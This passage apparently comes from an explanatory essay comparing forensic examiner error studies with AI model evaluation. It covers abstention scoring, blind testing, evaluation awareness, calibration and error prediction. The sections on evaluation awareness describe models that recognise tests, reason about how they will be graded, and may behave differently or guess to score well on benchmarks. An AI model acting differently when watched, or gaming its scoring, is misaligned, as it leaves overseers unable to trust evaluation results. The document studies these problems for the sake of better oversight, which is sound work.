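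The objection is valid for the failure rate, which mixes false statements with withheld ones, but it doesn't affect r. A laboratory director who learns that r is 0.87 knows that results depend heavily on how cases are assigned, and can act on that without deciding whether anyone made an error.

### Risk and coverage

*How to make better forensic decisions* describes the inconclusive option as a pair of thresholds on how similar two items look. Above the upper threshold the examiner declares a match, below the lower one a non-match, and in between the answer is "inconclusive". Moving the thresholds apart reduces errors without any gain in skill. AI researchers have the same problem with models that may abstain, and they deal with it by reporting two quantities together:

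coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered.

The rules for scoring inconclusive answers can be described in terms of coverage and risk. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners gave conclusive answers on 49.4% of different-source cartridge-case comparisons (coverage), and 1.86% of those answers were wrong (risk). PCAST uses risk as the error rate. The published rate of 0.92% is risk multiplied by coverage, so it can fall either because examiners make fewer mistakes or because they answer less often.

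Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 950 right and attaches a confidence score to each answer. The tester ranks the answers by confidence and calculates the results if the model had given only the most confident ones and abstained on the rest. The last three columns show the total score when a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 0, 3 or 19 points.

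| Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% | 950 | 800 | 0 |
| 95% | 25 of 950 | 2.6% | 925 | 850 | 450 |
| 80% | 10 of 800 | 1.3% | 790 | 760 | 600 |
| 50% | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 498 | 492 | 460 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives a *risk-coverage curve*. The best point on it depends on the penalty. With no penalty the model should answer everything, with a penalty of 3 it should skip the least certain 5%, and with a penalty of 19 it should skip 20%. In general, if an answer has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, answering is worthwhile when p − k(1 − p) is above zero, or

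p > k / (1 + k).

A penalty of 3 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 19 to 95%. The same reasoning applies to the examiner who weighs a false identification against an inconclusive answer.

The curve falls only if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the three imaginary systems, each 95% accurate, only system A has a falling curve, because its failures are recognisable. For systems B and C, the curve stays flat at about 5%.

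### Grading that rewards guessing

Most AI benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently.

The argument has two parts, and the first is about a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong at this stage.

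The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Over thousands of questions the guesser scores higher, so developers who select models by benchmark score will tend to select guessers. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match, using the formula above. They want this change in the main benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would do little while the others still reward guessing.

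The mathematics of the second part is hard to dispute, since an abstention can never score higher than a guess under right-or-wrong grading. It is less clear how much of models' actual guessing this explains. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer confident replies.

Results that OpenAI published with the paper show how much the scoring rule matters. They come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

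| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and the other model scores −4. Any penalty above about 0.04 of a point puts the other model ahead. These figures can't show which model is better at recognising its own mistakes, because we have only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Perhaps o4-mini would have done just as well if it had withheld the half of its answers it was least confident in.

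### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some newer benchmarks penalize wrong answers. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 factual questions. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention scores zero, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. In the first published results the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by abstaining on every question.

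Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, scored 13. It got a little over half of the questions right, but it usually guessed when it didn't know the answer, giving wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores illustrate the rule but don't show how current systems perform.

The 88% is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong instead of abstaining. That denominator can mislead as easily as those used in firearms research. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2. Its hallucination rate is 80%. A second model answers 20 correctly, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 50%. The second model looks more careful by this measure, but it gives five times as many wrong answers.

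A fixed penalty of one point for a wrong answer also sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. That may suit someone looking for ideas to check, but it is far too low for a pharmacist looking up a dose. A tester who publishes the whole risk-coverage curve lets each overseer choose a threshold, just as a full two-by-three table lets a court see how much weight each answer deserves as evidence.

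To find out whether a model abstains too readily, testers can ask it the abstained questions again and require an answer. If it gets 80% of them right, it was withholding answers that most users would have wanted, and if it gets 5% right, abstaining was sensible. Dror and Scurich raised the question of whether examiners abstain too readily, and Mattijssen and colleagues used a similar forced-choice design with firearms examiners. The test needs some questions with no right answer, such as ones based on a false assumption, because a model that never abstains on those is guessing, however well it does on the rest.

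## What changes when the tested party knows it is being tested

Nearly all the error rates given so far for human examiners come from people who knew they were being studied or tested. The main exception comes from the Houston laboratory, which slipped mock cases into ordinary work. People often behave differently when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the *Hawthorne effect*. A study can't measure the size of this effect if all its participants know they are being studied.

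Researchers had little choice about telling examiners they were being tested. Monson and colleagues explain that American rules protecting human research subjects required the FBI/Ames volunteers to know they were in a study. Ulery's team wrote that participants ideally would not know, but called slipping physical evidence into many laboratories' work "complex to the point of infeasibility" (quoted in the law review article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*). PCAST nevertheless wanted large laboratories to test their own examiners without their knowledge by about 2021, but few have published results.

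### More care and more caution

Knowing they are being tested can make people more careful, so they get more answers right. It can also make them more cautious, so they give fewer definite answers.

Clinical laboratories have taken extra care when they knew they were being tested. The law review article describes a study by the US Centers for Disease Control in which most laboratories had perfect scores on tests they knew about. The same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the samples were disguised as patients' samples. They had been giving the known tests to their most experienced staff, repeating the analysis or sending the sample to another laboratory. Hospital staff also take more care when they know they are being watched. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that their compliance with hand hygiene rules was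 24 percentage points higher under open observation than under covert observation.

Care lowers the risk, while caution lowers the coverage. Either can lead to the same published error rate, for example when an examiner compares bullets from different guns.

| Examiner's behaviour | Definite answers | False positives | Risk | False positive rate, counting inconclusive answers as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
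| As in ordinary casework | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| More careful | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| More cautious | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

People who know they are being tested may answer more cautiously or take more care, and either change halves the published error rate. Caution is detectable because inconclusive answers become more common than in casework. Extra care looks just like skill, so it can be detected only by comparing the results with those of people who didn't know about the test.

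### Houston's mock cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind tests of its firearms examiners in December 2015. They knew that tests were coming but not which cases they would be. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, and the law review article describe the procedure:

1. The firearms manager and an assistant who does no comparisons fire the guns. They use staff members' own guns, guns the police are about to destroy, or guns from the laboratory's reference collection.
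2. If they use more than one gun, they mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen. Examiners can't see the marks, but the manager can later tell which gun fired each item.
3. Quality-control staff package the items as the police would. They add a genuine police case number and the name of an officer who has agreed to take part.
4. The package goes to the police property room. A case manager who doesn't know which cases are tests collects it and assigns it to an examiner.
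5. A second examiner checks the first one's conclusions, as in real cases, and the manager or quality-control staff compare the final report with the ground truth.

Two examiners agree on each conclusion, so the results measure the laboratory's whole process rather than one person's accuracy. By June 2021, 11 examiners had completed 51 mock cases, which typically had about nine items each. The laboratory aims for mock cases to make up about 5% of its workload, or one a month for firearms.

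The hardest part of hiding a test is making the evidence look real. Bullets fired into a water tank come out cleaner than bullets that have hit a person or a wall, so staff have tried other targets, including a cow's liver. One examiner recognised a gun from the police property room because it "smelled familiar". In the toxicology section, analysts noticed that the handwriting on the forms was neater than police officers' usually is, so quality-control staff began filling them in with their non-dominant hand. Marking the evidence can also fail. In 12 bullet comparisons, nobody could establish the ground truth because the ultraviolet mark had rubbed off or was never there.

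Dutch police examiners had similar success at spotting tests. Researchers put 21 mock comparisons among 779 real cases, and the examiners recognised three as tests. All three contained cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which real requests rarely did.

Houston's director, Peter Stout, pays staff to report the tests they recognise, with a $10 gift card for a correct report and a $1 charge for a wrong one. Staff therefore gain on average by reporting any case with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being a test. Over about four years, across all the laboratory's sections, Stout gave out about a dozen cards and collected a couple of dollars. Staff were right about six times in seven, so they seem to have stayed silent unless they were fairly sure. The reports help the laboratory make better fakes, but they probably miss many weaker suspicions, which might also affect how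 people work. Neuman and colleagues' description of the examiners as "truly blind" is therefore too strong.

### When examiners recognised a test

Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports that three of the 11 examiners in Houston's blind tests had recognised mock samples. This allowed the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, with Stout and others, to compare recognised tests with unrecognised ones in an analysis published in 2025. Examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew the case was a test. Scurich called this "direct proof" that firearms examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested.

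Itiel Dror, who has worked with Scurich, drew a broader conclusion in a letter to the same journal, *Black-box studies do not reflect decisions and errors in casework* (2025). Dror wrote that the Houston data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies as run so far. The reasoning is that participants in those studies all know they are being tested, so if knowing changes their answers, the studies don't measure what examiners do in real cases.

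Max Guyll, who led the 2023 cartridge-case study, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions from the data, but declined to discuss them on the record. The forensic scientist Todd Weller, whose testimony the paper quotes, objected that the quotation lacked important context. Weller also said that comparing national studies, which follow a set design across many agencies, with tests inside one laboratory is "comparing apples to oranges". The journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation after people raised concerns about the paper, but Undark reported no outcome. Stout, who co-wrote the paper, also cautioned that the programme was designed for quality control, that the group is small, and that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 examiners in the country.

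The small group matters because chance did not decide who recognised which test. If the three examiners who spotted tests were already cautious people, they would have given more inconclusive answers even if knowing made no difference. The type of evidence could also distort the comparison. Neuman and colleagues found that 62% of bullet comparisons were inconclusive, against 22% of cartridge-case comparisons. One pair of examiners seemed unusually cautious until the team noticed that they had received more bullets. Analysts can adjust for such differences, but three examiners provide little data for doing so. A better experiment would randomly choose half of the mock cases and tell examiners that those cases were tests.

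Other evidence suggests that knowing about the test explains only part of the difference in inconclusive rates between studies and casework. Examiners surveyed by Scurich and colleagues in 2022 said that about 20% of casework results were inconclusive, but the share exceeded 50% in some studies. Raising 20% by 43.5% gives only 29%. Harder items could explain much of the remaining gap. In Houston's mock cases, which examiners mostly did not recognise as tests, about 40% of comparisons were inconclusive, and the laboratory had deliberately made many of them harder than casework.

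Even if the 43.5% figure is right, its effect on error rates is unclear. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners gave 1,434 inconclusive answers and made 26 false positives in 2,835 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. If knowing about the study raised the number of inconclusive answers by 43.5%, examiners would have given definite answers in about 435 of those inconclusive comparisons in casework. The false positive rate in casework would then depend on how many of those definite answers were wrong.

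| Share of the 435 extra answers that would be false positives | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1.9%, as for the other definite answers | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 8.6% |

The published rate is 0.9%. Houston's results can't show which row is closest, because its examiners made no false identifications or eliminations in the tests up to June 2021, whether or not they recognised the tests. For the same reason, those tests provide evidence about the examiners' caution but almost none about their care. Dror is right that inconclusive rates from open studies probably don't apply to casework. So far there is hardly any evidence about errors to support the stronger claim that the studies' error rates are worthless.

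### Measuring recognition in AI models

AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the interaction was meant to complete a practical task or to measure performance, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

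The team reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Newer models have since replaced these, and the trend gives no reason to expect less recognition from them.

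The figures depend on how the tester sets up the measurement. Questions chosen to work well on one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. In one experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variance in scores. A tester who takes real conversations from one company's model and test conversations from another's may partly be measuring writing style.

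Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests that possibility to it. If this raises all scores equally, AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly.

A second method looks for remarks about tests in the reasoning that models write before answering. This gives a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes a related measure, *verbalized metagaming*, which covers reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2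 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI reported more signs that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look there for signals that differ between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signals in every model it examined, at some stages of processing. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

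### From recognition to different results

These figures don't measure how much a model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues tested only whether models could recognise a test, so a model could reach an AUROC of 0.89 and still behave the same when tested. The best evidence of change comes from experiments they cite, in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested and saw safety-related behaviour shift. The signals can therefore affect results, but the size of the shift in one model on one test can't be used to correct results for other models and tests.

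Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave better because it knows it is being tested, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

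Versions of a model are harder to compare when newer ones recognise more tests. Suppose a model errs on 4% of tasks it takes to be real and on 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of a benchmark's tasks, its measured error rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.8%. If the next version recognises 80% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.6%. The benchmark shows a large improvement, but the error rate on users' real tasks is still 4%.

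An AI tester can run the randomised experiment that Houston couldn't. The tester gives the same model each item many times, adding a sentence stating that this is a test to half the runs and an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the other half, then compares the results item by item. The irrelevant sentence is needed because changing a prompt can alter answers for unrelated reasons, as the experiment with strings of nonsense words showed. This design measures the effect of telling the model it is being tested, which may differ from the effect of the model working it out. The items must also look real without the added sentence, or the model will recognise them as tests in both halves.

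Such an experiment should report risk and coverage separately, because models may not share the examiners' bias towards caution. Caution is the safe choice in most firearms studies, which appear to overstate how often examiners abstain in practice. Most AI benchmarks reward guessing, so a model that recognises one has a reason to guess more often than it would with a real user. If models respond to that incentive, benchmarks would understate how often models abstain in real use. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a model that recognises the test could instead refuse more often than it would in real use.

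### Replaying real conversations

The closest AI equivalent of a blind casework test uses real requests, so the tester doesn't have to invent a plausible user. In a method that Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2025, a tester takes a recorded conversation, removes the model's last reply, has another model write a new one, and examines the new reply.

The blog post *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation* describes how the company replayed 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, using a model it had not yet released. Models tested this way rarely recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI also applied the method to records from its coding agent, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra.

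A large replay can reveal rare failures. If testers checked all 1.3 million replies and found no case of a certain failure, they could be 95% confident that its true rate in similar conversations is below 2.3 per million. This assumes that the conversations are independent and that the checking misses nothing. Neither is quite true, since one user may supply many conversations and an automated checker makes mistakes. The result also covers only the kinds of requests people made in the past, and a more capable model may attract different ones.

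Replaying a single reply doesn't make the whole conversation natural for the new model, because the old model wrote the earlier replies and the user was responding to those. Li and colleagues had new models rewrite up to nine of the last messages, but the original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variance in how test-like the conversations seemed, about as much as before. With agents, the files and websites they used may also have changed, so testers have to simulate them, and a poor simulation may reveal that it is a test.

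Outsiders can rarely run such tests because the company holds the conversations. Li and colleagues had to use public collections of them, which probably don't match any one company's traffic. PCAST's condition that testers have no stake in the outcome is therefore hard to meet unless the company gives an independent tester access.

Replays also lack an answer key, because they use real requests whose right answers nobody knows in advance. Houston's staff know which gun fired each bullet, though they struggle to make the evidence look real. The lack of an answer key matters little when the failure is visible in the reply, such as deleting a file without permission, but a great deal for a wrong diagnosis or a subtle mistake in a contract, where experts have to work out the truth for each sampled item.

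A tester can combine real material with a known answer by planting something in the material, for instance by adding a bug to the program in a recorded coding session and asking the model to review it. The plant has to look natural, which was also Houston's problem. To check, the tester can show a separate copy of the model a mix of altered and unaltered sessions and ask which look like tests. If it picks out the altered sessions no more often than the others, the plants probably don't reveal the test.

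## Predicting whether a particular output is wrong

An overseer judging a single output needs to estimate e(x) for that item before anyone has worked out the right answer. Researchers have tried to estimate it from features of the item, the system's own confidence, disagreement between repeated runs, and people's guesses about where the system will fail. They can test each method by predicting errors on items with known answers and comparing the predictions with the actual errors.

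### How to score the predictions

Suppose a model attaches a confidence pᵢ to each of N answers, and let yᵢ be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers mostly use three measures:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and calculates Σ over bins of (answers in the bin / N) × |average confidence − share right|.
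- The *Brier score* is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)². Zero is perfect, and a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.
- *AUROC*, already used for how well models recognise tests, measures discrimination here. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one (ties count as half).

Three imaginary models, each right 95% of the time, get very different scores.

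| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0 | 0.048 | 0.5 |
| 99% on nine-tenths of the answers (99% of them right) and 59% on the rest (59% of them right) | 0 | 0.033 | 0.88 |
| 60% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one | 0.405 | 0.165 | 1 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding mistakes because it is the same for every answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this problem. An overseer who rechecked the least confident tenth of the second model's answers would find 82% of its mistakes.

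The third model has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, yet an overseer could find every mistake by rechecking the answers marked 50%. A tester can also repair its calibration easily, by measuring how often answers at each confidence level are right and replacing the stated confidence with that figure. The first model's confidence scores can't be repaired, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

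### Features of the item

Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014), in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, tried to predict from the images alone which pairs of prints examiners would get wrong. They gave 56 examiners a selection from 200 pairs, with three minutes for each pair and no option to answer "inconclusive". The examiners were right 91% of the time. They made no errors on 118 of the pairs, but 11 of the 12 who judged one particular pair got it wrong.

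The team measured features such as contrast, ridge clarity and the size of the latent print relative to the reference print, and combined them in a regression formula. Errors were less common when the ridges were clear in both prints, but more common when the latent print was relatively large. Kellman and colleagues suggest that distinctive regions are harder to find in a large print, and that a large print from the wrong finger has more room for accidental resemblances.

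The formula explained 91% of the variation in accuracy between pairs, but it included a separate adjustment for each pair, which nobody could know for a new pair. When the team held back 20 pairs and predicted their accuracy, the formula explained 64%. The team also used it to sort the 20 pairs into those that every examiner got right and those that at least one got wrong, and it sorted 15 correctly. Predicting "no errors" every time would have been right for 12, or 60%. A method with that accuracy would get at least 15 right about one time in eight, so this test is too small to show that the sorting works.

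*ADeLe*, short for "annotated demand levels", applies the same idea to language models on a much larger scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built it in four steps:

1. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which describes how to score an item from 0 to 5+ on one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves.
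2. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer, which is easier on a multiple-choice question.
3. Fifteen models answered the items. For each demand, the team plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only items on which no other demand was higher. The level at which the fitted curve reaches 50% is the model's ability, and the 18 abilities together make up its profile.
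4. For each model, the team trained a predictor called a random forest, which averages the results of many simple decision trees. It takes an item's 19 numbers and gives the probability that the model will answer correctly.

The profile explains failures in terms people can follow. For example, a model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail an item that demands 4. The Rasch model also compares ability with difficulty, but it can only estimate an item's difficulty from other results on that item. ADeLe gets the difficulty from the rubrics, so it can predict results on items that no model has tried.

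The team compared the predictor with two others that work from the text of the question. One was a Llama model trained to predict success, and the other used averaged numerical representations of the words. They tested all three on items from familiar tasks, from tasks left out of the training data, and from whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

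| Items | ADeLe, AUROC (ECE) | Trained Llama model, AUROC (ECE) | Word representations, AUROC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

Predicting a model's overall accuracy for every item would give an AUROC of 0.5. ADeLe does much better than that everywhere, but on familiar tasks its only advantage over the trained Llama model is better calibration. It distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than the Llama model only on new material, where all three predictors get worse. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, ADeLe's AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The predictor based on word representations did worse than chance on the new benchmarks for several models.

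Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so always predicting success would already be 71% accurate.

Some of ADeLe's discrimination also comes from differences that an overseer may not be able to use. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that a predictor given only three numbers (how unusual an item is, how much work it involves and how guessable it is) still does fairly well. Those numbers help separate a short multiple-choice question from a long open one, but they would help much less in a pharmacy where every question is short, open and about a dose. An AUROC measured across 63 varied tasks is therefore probably higher than the AUROC within any one of them.

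All 15 models are now old, and even for them the benchmarks had few items at the highest levels of demand. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales beyond 5. Without that extension, a current model's profile could not show where it fails.

### The system's own confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *ConfidenceBench*. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Fifty questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

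The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates, so it helps to compare each result with the score from stating the same confidence on every question. The Gemini model was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7%. Its confidence therefore contained information about which answers were right. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. The volunteer did about as well as the best models by being much better at judging which answers to trust, though this is one person on one set of questions.

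A later model, GPT-5.6-sol, hardly varied its confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, reports that the model gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of at least 90% in the buried-evidence condition. Its confidence on those 118 answers averaged 98%, but only 81% of them were right. Four of the five less confident answers were wrong, so low confidence was a good warning when it occurred. But an overseer who rechecked only those five answers would have found 4 of the 26 mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more, and its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy.

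Models can also forecast whether they will succeed before they try. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis. They told it to choose only conjectures it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities averaged 62%, but it settled nine of the problems, or 10%, with machine-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

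The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.9. Five of the nine also belonged to two groups of linked problems, which weakens the evidence further.

Researchers with access to a model can estimate whether its answer is right without asking how confident it is. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that, on average across five models, word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence expressed in words did. *Confidence and Calibration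 of Activation Oracles* (2026) compared five methods on four models trained to interpret other models' internals, and confidence stated as a number had the worst AUROC and the worst ECE every time.

Probing a model's internals doesn't always distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated confidence of a small forecasting model. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A tester could have corrected most of the miscalibration without a probe, by replacing 93% with 70%. That correction would not help where stated confidence ranks answers poorly, as it did on questions from one news source, where its AUROC fell to 0.59.

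A sign that an answer is right can even become a sign that it is wrong when the model runs in a different mode. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. In the smaller model, a high probability on the words of the answer was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when it was on. An overseer who tested this signal in one mode and relied on it in the other would have rechecked the answers most likely to be right.

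### Disagreement between repeated runs

An overseer can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures how much they disagree. Software groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ q ln q over all groups, where q is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and an even split between two meanings scores 0.69. A higher score is supposed to indicate a higher chance of error.

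Semantic entropy works well for detecting errors that vary from run to run. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguished these from self-consistent errors, where 15 further answers all meant the same as the first, wrong one. They tested four small models on two sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 for the self-consistent ones.

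The second result is almost true by definition. Self-consistent errors show no disagreement across reruns, while some right answers show a little, so these errors tend to look at least as trustworthy as right answers. Other signals also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. Probes trained and tested on the same set of questions had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 for the errors that varied and 0.75 to 0.86 for the self-consistent ones. The models' internal activity therefore contained some trace of mistakes that more reruns would not have exposed.

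Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If this continued in later models, disagreement would catch a shrinking share of their errors. The largest model they compared had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

Althoubi provides more recent evidence that agreement can become less informative as models improve. For each question, suppose a model gives n wrong answers over repeated runs, of which nₐ are the particular answer a. The chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are the same is

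Σ over a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The consistency of a model's errors on a question can be measured as the share of pairs of wrong answers that match. If three out of four wrong answers are the same, three of the six pairs match, so the share is 0.5. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 eight times on each question from five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share for both sizes on all five benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model.

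Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. An overseer should still prefer the reasoning model, but when it makes a mistake, its runs are more likely to make the same one.

This and the finding by Hägele's team that longer reasoning goes with more random errors can both be true, because the team's measure depends on how often a run is wrong, while Althoubi's depends on whether the wrong runs agree. If a model gives the same wrong answer on half of its runs and the right answer on the rest, its errors are partly random by the team's measure and completely concentrated by Althoubi's.

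Althoubi tested seven ways of combining agreement with confidence, such as giving confident runs more weight in a vote, on eight models and five benchmarks. None reliably beat a plain majority vote, and the weighted votes chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. A signal that is good at separating easy questions from hard ones can still be little help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

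### People's guesses about where a model will fail

Without any of these tools, users rely on their own sense of what a model can do, based on the question, the answer and their past experience with the model. Zhou and colleagues' supplement reviews four studies, and none of them is encouraging:

- Nicholas Carlini invited people to forecast which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. Their predictions were only slightly better than chance.
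- Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that people who had seen some of a model's answers tended to overestimate how well it would do on others, especially with larger models and when mistakes were costly.
- Lexin Zhou's earlier work found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable.
- Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's explanation did not enable people to tell reliably whether a statement was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the model was right.

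This may be partly because people judge a model as they would judge a person. Someone who can solve a difficult integral can almost certainly add two fractions, so one impressive answer is good evidence about easier questions. That inference was much less reliable for the models in these studies. Developers have since replaced the models in all four studies, and newer models make fewer mistakes on easy questions, though this also gives users less chance to learn where the remaining mistakes are.

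Fingerprint examiners did better at predicting errors when they rated the difficulty of comparisons they had just made. In Kellman's study, the correlation between the average difficulty rating of a pair of prints and examiners' accuracy on it was −0.50. Adding the ratings to the image measurements raised the number of correctly sorted pairs from 15 to 17 out of 20, but made the predictions of exact accuracy worse. The ratings were averaged over about ten experts per pair, and a laboratory would rarely have that many in a real case.

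### Why some errors remain unpredictable

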